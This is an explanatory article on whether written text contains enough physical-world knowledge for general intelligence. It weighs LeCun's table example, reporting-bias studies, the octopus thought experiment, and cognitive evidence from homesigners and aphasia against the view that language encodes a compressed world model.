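# Whether written text contains enough knowledge of the physical world for general intelligence

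## The claim, and what "enough knowledge" could mean

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Researchers disagree about how much such a system can learn about the physical world from writing alone, and whether that is enough for general intelligence, roughly the ability to think through and do whatever a capable person can. The best-known example comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. In episode #258 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, released on 22 January 2022, LeCun asked the host to picture an object on a table and someone pushing the table. Anyone can see that the object will move with it. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," LeCun said, and he concluded that a machine that learns from text will never learn it, not even a "GPT 5000".

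The remark came nearly an hour into a conversation about self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its own data and needs no human labels. LeCun had just said that a machine able to predict video would be on a path to physical common sense, and that text holds only a tiny part of what one needs to know about the world. There was also a precedent in view: Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades writing down common-sense facts by hand, an approach LeCun called basically hopeless. Fridman suggested that ten million such facts might at least give a machine a head start. LeCun's answer was that a cat knows about the table too. (The smartphone that sits on the table in some retellings was Fridman's addition.)

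That passage makes three claims, and one could be true even if another is false. LeCun hedged the first, that no text explains what happens to the object. The second, which he did not hedge, is that a machine cannot learn from text what no text explains. That claim needs a further premise, because a learner might work out from many sentences about trays, carts and ships' cabins something that no single sentence states. The third and broadest claim is that no machine can become intelligent from text alone. It could be true even if the table example is wrong, as long as enough other knowledge is missing from the written record.

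### How a text-only model learns

A text-only model is a language model trained only on writing, with no images, sound, video or robot data. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually full figures for one such model, TypewriterLM, which was trained on English books and records from 1700 to 1913.

The developers first split the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. Each token is usually a word or part of a word. For TypewriterLM, an algorithm built a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens by repeatedly merging the character sequences that most often appear next to each other. Every token has a number, so the corpus becomes a sequence of about 54 billion numbers.

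The network takes up to 8,192 tokens of that string, in this case, and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. LeCun described the same step on the Lex Fridman Podcast, using a word blanked out mid-sentence. If the sentence is about a cat chasing something in the kitchen, a network scores perhaps 100,000 words, and only a few, such as "mouse", make sense.

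The computer then corrects the network. It looks up the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next; the lower the probability, the larger the error. Working backwards through the network, it calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, would have reduced the error, and it adjusts them all accordingly. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion weights, and its developers ran this cycle over about 140 billion tokens, or 2.59 passes through the corpus. Commercial-scale runs are far longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, in batches of at most 94.4 million tokens. That is at least about 350,000 rounds of adjustment.

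Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She shoved the table and the cup slid." Training adjusts the model's weights slightly to make "slid" more likely after "She shoved the table and the cup" and in similar contexts. Nothing in the procedure marks the sentence as physics, or even as true. The only feedback is the writer's next word, so a regularity of the physical world can shape the weights only where it leaves a trace in what people write.

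This training produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on instructions and responses, and often with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This later stage, called post-training, matters a good deal for testing LeCun's claim.

### Three meanings of "enough"

In the least demanding sense, text contains enough knowledge if a model trained on it can answer questions about familiar physical facts, such as what happens to a cup when someone pushes the table it is on. Later models answer this question correctly, but a correct answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Transcripts of LeCun's remark are on the internet, so recent training data may include the question together with its answer.

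Predicting what happens in new situations requires more. The cup moves with the table only because friction drags it along, and it keeps up only while the table's acceleration stays below *μg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between cup and tabletop and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. If *μ* is 0.3, a table that accelerates faster than about 2.9 metres per second squared slides out from under the cup. A solid ball that rolls without slipping picks up only two-sevenths of the table's acceleration, so it drifts towards the back edge. A system that had only the sentence "objects move with the table" would get the ball wrong. A tester would describe arrangements that nobody has written about, such as a cup hung from the ceiling so that it barely touches the table, ask for the outcome, and then ask how it changes with a harder push.

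A world model, as LeCun uses the term, makes this kind of prediction. In his definition, as reported by Brown University (2026), it takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows, so it can be used for planning. On the podcast, LeCun gave the example of a driver beside a cliff, who can foresee what turning the wheel would do. A learner without any such model would have to go over the edge thousands of times to learn this.

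Controlling a body is different again, and the test is to have a robot push the table across the room without upsetting the cup. Good prediction helps the robot choose a gentle push, but it must also find the table's edge with its camera, keep the force steady, and correct itself within a fraction of a second when a leg catches on the rug. A physicist who can derive the two-sevenths may still spill the coffee when pushing the table. Google DeepMind (2026) in a sense offers physical reasoning separately from control. Its Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for spatial and physical reasoning, accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so a separate system has to move the arm. Control can also exist without the ability to answer questions, since LeCun's cat moves around on tables easily but cannot answer questions about them.

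A text-only system cannot take the robot test unaided. A person or another program has to convert the camera's images into words or numbers, and the converter adds its own knowledge in the process.

### Why the strongest models do not settle the matter

Testing the best available model on the cup, the ball and the short push would not isolate what it learned from text, because the leading systems are multimodal, meaning that they also learn from images, sound or video. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Part of the audio and video went in as text (transcripts, captions or other descriptions), but the summary does not give the proportion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a similar mixture, followed by reinforcement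 learning and training on human preferences.

Pictures are the obvious trouble, since a model might owe its answer about the cup to photographs and not to prose. The other ingredients spoil the test less visibly:

- **Human feedback.** People who have pushed tables all their lives judge the model's answers. Their judgements bring in physical experience that need never have appeared in the written record.
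- **Synthetic data.** This is training material that other models generate. OpenAI used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to make some of Astra's. If the older model learned from images, its text may pass on what it got from them.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The system learns from how its own attempts score, for example whether a program ran correctly. That is a kind of trial and error, and no author wrote it down.

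According to OpenAI, Astra's training also involved the last of these, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that other models had a significant role in supervising it. When Astra gets the table right, nobody can tell which source is responsible.

Some large models are pretrained only on text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two, pretrained on trillions of tokens. Their knowledge runs to June 2024, more than two years after the podcast, and after pretraining OpenAI applied reinforcement learning much like that used for its o3 model. The sources that *DeepSeek-V4* lists are also text (mathematics, code, web pages, long documents), and pretraining was again followed by reinforcement learning, along with distillation, in which one model learns to match others. Such models provide useful evidence on new physical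 arrangements, but their answers to the table question itself may simply repeat the internet.

Telling a model to disregard what it has read does not fix this. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of economic forecasting, cites a finding that a 52% gap remains between ignorance simulated this way and true ignorance. Testers also can't rely on a model's published cutoff date. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that the date usually describes the pretraining data, and developers may add newer material in post-training.

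### What a clean test would need

The tester would have to control the training data from the start. All of it, including the post-training data, should be human writing from before anyone discussed the test questions and before image-trained models began adding text to the web. The questions should include unfamiliar arrangements as well as the familiar cup. Ideally, the tester would also train a second model, with the same design and computing budget, on the same text plus images, so that the difference between the two models' scores measures what the images contributed.

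The model must also be capable enough for its failures to be evidence about text. If a text-only model passes a test, then text contains enough knowledge for that test, but a failure shows only that this particular model did not learn enough from text to pass.

The closest approaches so far are models trained on historical text, most of them built for other purposes. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its "modern twin" has the same architecture but was trained on web text. This is the right kind of comparison, though neither model was trained on pictures. Keeping later facts out was hard. An early version could list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the larger 13-billion-weight model can give some details of the United Nations and the division of Germany, presumably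 from modern introductions and misdated documents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers in post-training, so a present-day model also shaped them.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing TypewriterLM's training responses to contain only words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus still wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples. To check whether later knowledge had leaked in, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to events after the cutoff, as expected, while those from Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed comparatively flat across the centuries.

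TypewriterLM is a weak model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, the base model scored 27.9%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6%. If TypewriterLM failed on the rolling ball, a defender of text could fairly blame the model rather than the text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would be much better for this test.

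### The main camps

LeCun and his supporters hold that most human knowledge comes from observing and acting in the world, a view he repeated in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. Their opponents hold that language contains a compressed model of the world, which a strong enough learner can recover. A middle group accepts text as a source of facts and reasoning but expects it to fall short on perception or bodily skill. Others doubt that general intelligence requires physical skill at all. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* reports that philosophers also disagree about grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to through perception or action.

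## The case that most physical knowledge was never written down

Seven months after the podcast, Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language*, turned the thought behind the table remark into a full argument. Jacob Browning was a postdoctoral researcher at New York University working on the philosophy of AI. The magazine *Noema* published the essay in August 2022, soon after a Google engineer had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA a person. The argument has five premises:

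1. Language is only one format for knowledge. It is good at discrete objects, their properties and their relations, and bad at irregular shapes, the motion of objects and the workings of a complex mechanism. Pictures have other strengths and weaknesses (nobody can draw "either Picasso or Twombly"), and so does trained skill.
2. Language is a low-bandwidth code. A sentence on its own conveys little and is often ambiguous: the pen in "the box was in the pen" could be for writing or for a toddler.
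3. People understand each other anyway, because readers and listeners supply the missing background.
4. That background is nonlinguistic. People acquire it by watching the world, exploring it and copying one another.
5. A system that trains on language alone gets the code without the background.

Browning and LeCun conclude that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, even if its training continued "until the heat death of the universe".

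Browning and LeCun grant that language models pick up background for a sentence from the text around it, and that guessing the next word forces a model to learn how to explain a joke or solve a logic puzzle. They call the result genuine but shallow understanding, like that of a student who has mastered the professor's jargon. But if models can recover some of the background from text, the argument needs a reason why they can't recover the rest. The essay cites research on reading, which suggests that how well children understand a passage depends mostly on what they already know about its topic. That supports the claim that readers supply background, but it doesn't show that the background is nonlinguistic, since a child may have learned it from other books. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Browning and LeCun wrote that the systems of 2022 had an attention span of roughly a paragraph,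 whereas even TypewriterLM, the weak model trained on pre-1913 text, takes in about twenty pages.

### Why people leave out the obvious

A better reason to think that text lacks the background is reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by fifteen to one. Writers mentioned somebody's eyes almost 400 times as often as somebody's spleen, though nearly everyone has both. According to official figures, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

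Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. First, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, so they don't say "I paid for the book and then I owned it." Second, people write about what interests them, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of houses burned but not the number of chipmunks killed. Hand-built databases have the same bias. Cyc, which LeCun called hopeless, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its database included only famous people from that era.

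For the cup on the table, the important part of Gordon and Van Durme's paper is its list of facts that people hardly ever state because the knowledge is innate or learned by handling objects before they can talk. For example, solid objects keep their shape, and nobody can grab something out of reach or walk through a wall. Such omissions would make LeCun's "no text explains this" true, but the paper's counts don't establish it. The counts show that text gets frequencies wrong, not that it leaves facts out altogether, and Gordon and Van Durme compiled the list by reflection, without searching text for the facts.

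### Recovering what nobody stated

The same paper contains the standard reply. A writer who leaves out a fact still visibly relies on it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "The tree had no branches" would be pointless to say unless trees usually had them. One of the paper's examples is physical: "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break."

The word "but" in this sentence shows that the writer expected the glass to break and assumed the reader did too, because writers use "but" when what follows goes against what the reader would expect. A learner that only tallied outcomes would miss this and take the sentence as evidence that glasses survive falls. Other sentences add conditions. People write "luckily it landed on the rug" but not "luckily it landed on the concrete." From enough remarks like these, a learner could rank floors by how likely they are to break a glass,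 although no author ever wrote down the ranking. It couldn't learn from them what height a tumbler must fall from to break on an oak floor, or how far the pieces scatter. Those numbers would have to come from another kind of writing, such as an engineer's test report. In this example, then, the reply works for the direction of an effect and for rough comparisons, but fails for quantities.

Text can imply that an outcome is normal by calling the exception surprising, but a given model may not be able to make that inference. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this with questions that describe an event and offer two possible causes or effects. In one, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and she either loses her appetite or pours milk into the bowl. The researchers first had each model score sentences such as "As a result, she lost her appetite."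 They then added sentences that presented the opposite outcome as surprising ("But surprisingly she did not lose her appetite"). The 2020 models could not use this clue. The best one got 61% right without the additions and 60% with them. Always choosing the answer position that was more often correct would have given 55%. The models connected related words but ignored negation. One rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions "yet, for some reason" his eyes did not water.

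### What the models of 2020 and 2021 absorbed

Shwartz and Choi also compared how often people do various things, according to US statistics, with the scores that three language models gave the same actions. BERT and RoBERTa fill in blanked-out words, while GPT-2 continues a text. The researchers measured the mismatch using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Raw word counts from the web scored 2.94, RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77, so the models were further from real life than the biased web text was. BERT's top suggestion for completing "The person is" was "killed". Its training data included Wikipedia, which has articles about many dead people. The models did reproduce some facts that people seldom write down. The first GPT model continued "The man turned on the faucet" with water running in a steady stream, although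 GPT-2, on one setting, continued it with the man's blood spraying everywhere.

Colour gives a cleaner measurement because researchers can ask people for the right answer. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues paid people to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers also mentioned colour less often for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, than for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. The researchers then asked 14 text-only models to complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the models' colour rankings for one-colour objects scored 63 against the word counts and 40 against people's judgements. Paik and colleagues concluded that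 reporting bias inherently limits text-only training.

Less than a year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) contradicted that conclusion by testing much larger text models on the same objects. For one-colour objects, choosing the colour that most often precedes the noun in books is right 44% of the time, and the best of the earlier models had done no better. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82% and Google's PaLM 81%, while the smallest GPT-3 model scored 20%. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to human judgement, while their agreement with the word counts levelled off or fell. Liu and colleagues caution that the big models may have memorised longer passages that do state typical colours, which counts of two- and three-word phrases would miss. Even so, the bias in the text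 did not prevent the largest models from learning most of the typical colours.

By 2026 some models were making the opposite mistake, overrating the usual instead of the unusual. *CounterCount* (2026) describes a test of 16 vision-language models on pictures altered to show an unusual number of some feature. The models gave the usual number in 39% of their answers, which accounted for 77% of their errors, while people were right 97.5% of the time. Because these models learned from images as well as text, the result doesn't show where they learned what is usual.

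Images don't remove reporting bias either, because people write the captions. Someone who posts a photograph of a boy throwing a ball doesn't add that the ball will come down. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images, describe where things are in relation to each other. Enlarging an open model that matches pictures to captions did not improve its performance on "left of" or "before". Commercial models from 2024 did far better (GPT-4o scored 91.5% on spatial relations and 95% on before and after), but their makers keep the training data secret, so either scale or specially commissioned captions could explain the results.

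The researchers also asked people to caption the same 100 pictures under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 2% of captions mentioned anything about before or after, and 2% mentioned something that was absent. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 44% and 52%. This matters for Browning and LeCun's argument, which does not distinguish knowledge that nobody writes down from knowledge that nobody *can* write down. At least for position, order in time and absence, people could write the knowledge down but had seen no reason to, and a developer can fix that by paying them to do it.

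### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The argument from reporting bias is that the written record has gaps. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), makes the more radical argument that even unlimited text would not teach a machine what any of it means. The dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on it.

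By "form" Bender and Koller mean the observable part of language: ink, bytes, sounds. By "meaning" they mean a relation between form and something outside language. In their notation it is *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is the intention that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand an utterance is to get from *e* to *i*. A text-only model meets only the *e*'s, so on their account it has no data from which to learn the pairing. They illustrate this with a story:

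1. Two English speakers, A and B, live stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an undersea cable.
2. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it predicts B's replies accurately.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to hang together.
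4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's experiences with it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply.
5. A bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Here the octopus has nothing to offer.

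Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

An obvious objection is that Bender and Koller's conclusion follows from their definition. If meaning *is* a link to things outside language, text alone can't supply it. But that doesn't imply that the octopus would give bad advice. A can see the sticks and so can connect the word to the objects without help. A needs knowledge from the other end of the cable about how sticks, cord and bears behave. Bender and Koller do also predict bad advice, since they say that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. That prediction, unlike the definition, can be tested against evidence.

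The octopus also has far less to learn from than a language model does. It has only overheard two castaways chatting, while a language model trains on survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This is a good argument against a learner that memorises, but one that generalises doesn't need to have stored the reply. The larger models' success with colours is a modest example of getting past the surface statistics.

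Colleagues raised a harder objection to the paper's second puzzle, in which a model reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program run. Bender and Koller say that the model could not work out what a program does. The colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but said that the tests amount to partial grounding and that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise them. Much ordinary prose, such as recipes, accident reports and laboratory notebooks, also pairs actions with their results. If such pairs count as partial grounding, much of the written record is partly grounded, and the claim about pure form applies to much less of it than first appears.

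Bender and Koller acknowledged that translation could provide a counterexample. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. They wrote that if these systems ever performed as well as those trained on matched sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, though one could infer instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If someone draws that inference for every task, no test score can count against their theory, so it predicts nothing about what the machines will be able to do. Bender and Koller exempt systems that train on more than text prediction, such as data in which people have labelled how one passage relates to another. Most present-day chatbots are also trained with human feedback and reinforcement learning, so they fall at least partly outside the argument.

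### Five levels of experience

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) sort learners into five "World Scopes", each with access to more of the world than the last: a curated body of text, the whole written internet, sights and sounds, physical action, and social life. They also call perception the foremost source of reporting bias, because people don't write down what they assume everyone can see and hear.

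Their best illustration is the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with a small body of text can say little except that all three words are nouns for things one can hold. A learner with the text of the internet can add that oranges and baseballs both roll, but has no feel for their texture, firmness or relative size. A learner with video may see how much each object deforms but misjudge the force required, since people treat baseballs much more roughly. On this account, only a learner that has handled the objects appreciates that an orange feels like a baseball in the hand but, like a banana, has a peel and is food. Similarly, a system that has watched a great deal of video might judge whether a car will fit through a tunnel, but would probably not know whether a paper or a ceramic plate makes the better frisbee, because it has never thrown either.

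These placements are the researchers' untested judgements. They also assume that each learner is limited to what it could have found out for itself. Most people who know that baseballs are harder than oranges have held both, but someone who had held neither could learn it by being told, and text mainly offers other people's experience. Bisk and colleagues had one piece of evidence that learning from text was reaching its limits. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, models with 1.5 to 17 billion weights all stayed below 68%, and GPT-3, ten times the size of the largest of these, gained only eight points. In the colour results, by contrast, the GPT-3 family made its biggest jump, from 54% to 82%, at the last step up in size.

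### Infants, mice and a bumped table

Cognitive scientists also make this case, using creatures that cannot read. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) of MIT points out that a mouse has a brain about a thousand times smaller than a person's, no language and no massive training data, yet it moves and manipulates objects successfully in new situations. Infants also reason about the world before they can speak. He infers that intelligence starts with an ability to model the world, which language later extends enormously. He contrasts "growing up" from that ability with "scaling up" from text, though he calls the latter "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars".

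Mice have physical knowledge without language, so such knowledge doesn't require language. But no mouse has tried to acquire it through language, so the example doesn't show that language is insufficient. LeCun hopes that a system will learn how the world works by watching it. Tenenbaum says that brains have the core abilities from the start, and that these abilities do not simply emerge from predicting patterns in images or speech. If Tenenbaum is right, video alone is also the wrong starting point.

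Tenenbaum and colleagues showed people pictures of tables with stacks of red and yellow blocks and asked which colour would lose more blocks to the floor if something bumped the table. A program that simulates such scenes with approximate, video-game-style physics came close to people's answers. The researchers then replaced the pictures with descriptions, such as "a tall stack of red blocks". A language model translated each description into code for the simulator, and the average over a few translations and runs predicted people's judgements almost as well as the simulator had with pictures.

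The simulator supplied the physics, and Tenenbaum acknowledges that human scientists have written at least part of the world-modelling code in each domain where the method predicts people well. So the experiment doesn't show that a language model learned mechanics from text. It does count against the low-bandwidth premise, at least for tabletops, because a few sentences carried enough information to set up the scene. Tenenbaum also reports that in a January 2025 study, even models trained on images struggled to judge whether a stack of blocks in a picture would stand, though they could name the blocks' colours.

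### LeCun's position in 2026

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) presents a conversation in which LeCun, by then executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, restated his view to James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day equal people in every domain, but he objects to the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. He also disagrees that current methods need only more scale. He says today's systems don't come close to animals in their understanding of the physical world or their ability to plan.

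In the 2022 *Noema* essay he blamed the poverty of language, but in 2026 he mostly blames the method. He says next-word prediction works because there are finitely many words, so a network can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. Developers have tried cutting video into small squares and feeding them to a large model as if they were words, but he thinks this "doesn't work that well". On this view, adding sights and sounds to a language model would not solve the problem.

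His alternative, called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), trains two parts together. An encoder turns the input into an abstract description that omits unpredictable details, and a predictor forecasts the next description rather than the pixels. The ideal gas law similarly gives the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. But the encoder can produce the same description for every input, which makes prediction easy but useless.

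LeCun has two further complaints about language models. The first is that a pure language model produces its words in order and doesn't search for a series of actions that would reach a goal. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and select the best, which he regards as a very primitive form of search. The second is that developers improve models by training them on expert answers, so he expects the models to produce nonsense whenever a question falls outside what the experts covered. Tests on unfamiliar problems can check this prediction.

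LeCun says that at about eight months, babies in high chairs drop toy after toy and watch each one fall, and that a helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule they have just worked out. A text-only system can't do such experiments. But LeCun also allows that acting on the world is not the only way to learn how it behaves. Astronomers learned to predict the planets' paths without being able to move one, and the predictions became much simpler once they put the Sun in the middle. A system that reads is in a similar position, but it also has reports from people who did drop things. By LeCun's reasoning, then, its prospects depend less on whether it can act than on whether training to predict the next word leads it to a good representation of what those people saw.

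## The case that language holds a compressed model of the world

In March 2023 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a public debate on whether language models need grounding in the senses to think and understand. LeCun, Browning and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake argued that they do, against the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan.

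Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) suggest in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that learning language may be what makes a machine intelligent. AI researchers had long assumed the reverse, that a machine would master language once it was intelligent enough. They argue that a vocabulary stores abstractions that many people worked out over many generations, and that a powerful learner trained to predict text recovers much of the structure that produced it, which they describe as "the world through human eyes". The result is a compressed model of the world that keeps the regularities and drops most of the detail, much as "unsupported things fall" summarizes millions of separate falls.

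### Words as stored discoveries

Lupyan and colleagues' main example is number. Hardly anyone could invent a word for exactly seven things, but a child who learns the word "seven" with the rest of the language learns the idea too. They think every language contains thousands of such abstractions, all much easier to learn than to reinvent.

Physical words may work in the same way. English speakers say that coffee, sand and marbles spill, but not that a plate does. A model that has learned which nouns go with "spill" has roughly sorted things by whether they pour, even if no author wrote out the list. "Fragile" and "top-heavy" likewise carry information about what happens to an object when someone drops or pushes it. If this is right, it partly answers the argument from reporting bias, because writers who leave out obvious facts still use words that earlier speakers developed to fit those facts.

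The other half of the argument is that training a model to predict text pushes it to learn about what the text describes. A model can predict "morning" after "Good" with little more than a count of which words follow which, but other continuations depend on what a character wants or what heat does to butter. Lupyan and colleagues borrow a line from social media, that ChatGPT does "whatever it takes" to predict the next token. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a similar argument. Lupyan and colleagues add that models learned from language some abilities that researchers had thought a learner must already have, such as working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They also cite findings that models recover relations between colours and other perceptual qualities. But the systems they name, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are now multimodal, so they are not a clean test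 of what a model can learn from text alone.

Lupyan and colleagues expect nonlinguistic data to be enough for the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, and usually more effective than language. They attribute to language the part of human intelligence that cats lack, so LeCun's cat, which knows about tables without having read about them, is not a counterexample to their view.

### Counting without number words

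Researchers have studied people with little access to language to find out what it contributes. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who could not hear Spanish and had never learned a sign language. Such people are called homesigners because they communicate with family and friends in gestures they invented. All four had jobs and could tell which banknotes were worth more.

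In one set of tasks, the homesigners saw or felt a number of objects and had to produce the same number. They were right on 93% of trials with up to three objects but on only 33% with more than three. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school scored 91% on the larger sets, and deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%. The homesigners' wrong answers were usually close. One homesigner, retelling a story about ten sheep, held up nine fingers. They also understood that a set has an exact size, since they changed their finger count in the right direction 92.5% of the time when an experimenter added objects to a box or took some out. But they had no reliable way of arriving at the number, even though they had lived all their lives among people who count.

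The Tsimane' of Bolivia provide a finer test because some of them can count much further than others. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) found in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* that people switched from matching quantities exactly to estimating them once the quantities went beyond the number words they knew. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026), twelve speakers of Awetý, which has twenty number words, did about as well as Portuguese speakers on nonverbal tasks with quantities up to twenty. This fits the pattern, but the study didn't test whether exact matching breaks down above twenty.

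*Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* (2022) describes contrary evidence from a comparison of children in Melbourne with Indigenous Australian children whose languages have no words for high exact numbers. The two groups scored equally well on exact number tasks, but the Melbourne children relied on language while the Indigenous children used the spatial arrangement of the objects. In an MIT news release republished by Medical Xpress (2022), Edward Gibson, who worked on the Tsimane' study, said that people need some way of representing larger numbers, but that fingers might work as well as words. This matters little for a machine that reads, since its training text contains digits as well as number words.

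Number is a good example for Lupyan's side, because exact quantities above three or four are hard to grasp without a tool that somebody else invented. LeCun's cup on the moving table is a much weaker one, because infants learn about support and falling before they can talk. The stored-discovery argument is therefore stronger for concepts such as friction or momentum, which took centuries to work out, than for the everyday facts in LeCun's example.

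### Watching people without talking to them

Theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know and believe, is another skill that Lupyan and colleagues trace to language. They cite *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017), in which four adult homesigners chose the best of three plates, holding one, two and four cookies. Everyone picked the plate with four cookies, then discovered that those cookies were fake. A newcomer then came in, and the participants could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose.

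The right answer is the plate of fakes, since the newcomer doesn't know they are fake. All four homesigners predicted the plate with the two real cookies. They also failed a similar test with a matchbox that contained a key. Yet they did as well as the comparison groups at judging what another person could see and how an object looked from that person's side of the table. Their difficulty seems to have been specifically with beliefs.

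These results count against the idea that people learn most of what matters by observation, since the homesigners had spent some thirty years watching other people. But four homesigners are a very small sample, and language did not guarantee success. Of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, four failed the cookie test and five failed the matchbox test. Schooling may also have mattered, and the homesigners had hardly any schooling or language.

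### Reasoning after a stroke

Researchers can study people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, to test whether adults still need language once they have learned to think. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, analysed the scores of 60 people who had had a stroke in the left half of the brain. When asked to arrange shuffled pictures into a story, the 37 patients with aphasia averaged 34.8% and the others 60.8%. In an easier task, pointing to what was missing from a drawing, the averages were 49.0% and 68.5%, a gap that was not statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, time since the stroke and amount of brain damage.

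Baldo and colleagues infer that language supports complex reasoning in particular, but their data only weakly support this. The patients with aphasia had about four times as much damaged tissue on average as those without it, a difference that statistical adjustment may not fully correct for. By the test's own norms, more of them also scored in the impaired range on the easier task (18.9%) than on the story task (13.5%), although one would expect the opposite if losing language mainly harmed reasoning.

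Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) make the main objection to Lupyan's view of the human mind in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They point to people with severe aphasia who can no longer put a thought into words or follow a sentence, but who still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and understand what somebody else believes. In brain scans of healthy people, the network of regions that responds to spoken, written and signed language is largely inactive during arithmetic, logic and thinking about other minds. Conversely, many people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have an intellectual disability but close to typical language.

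Fedorenko and colleagues have the better evidence on adult reasoning. One person who reasons well with almost no language shows that reasoning is possible without it, whereas a low average among stroke patients may only mean that their strokes also damaged neighbouring brain regions.

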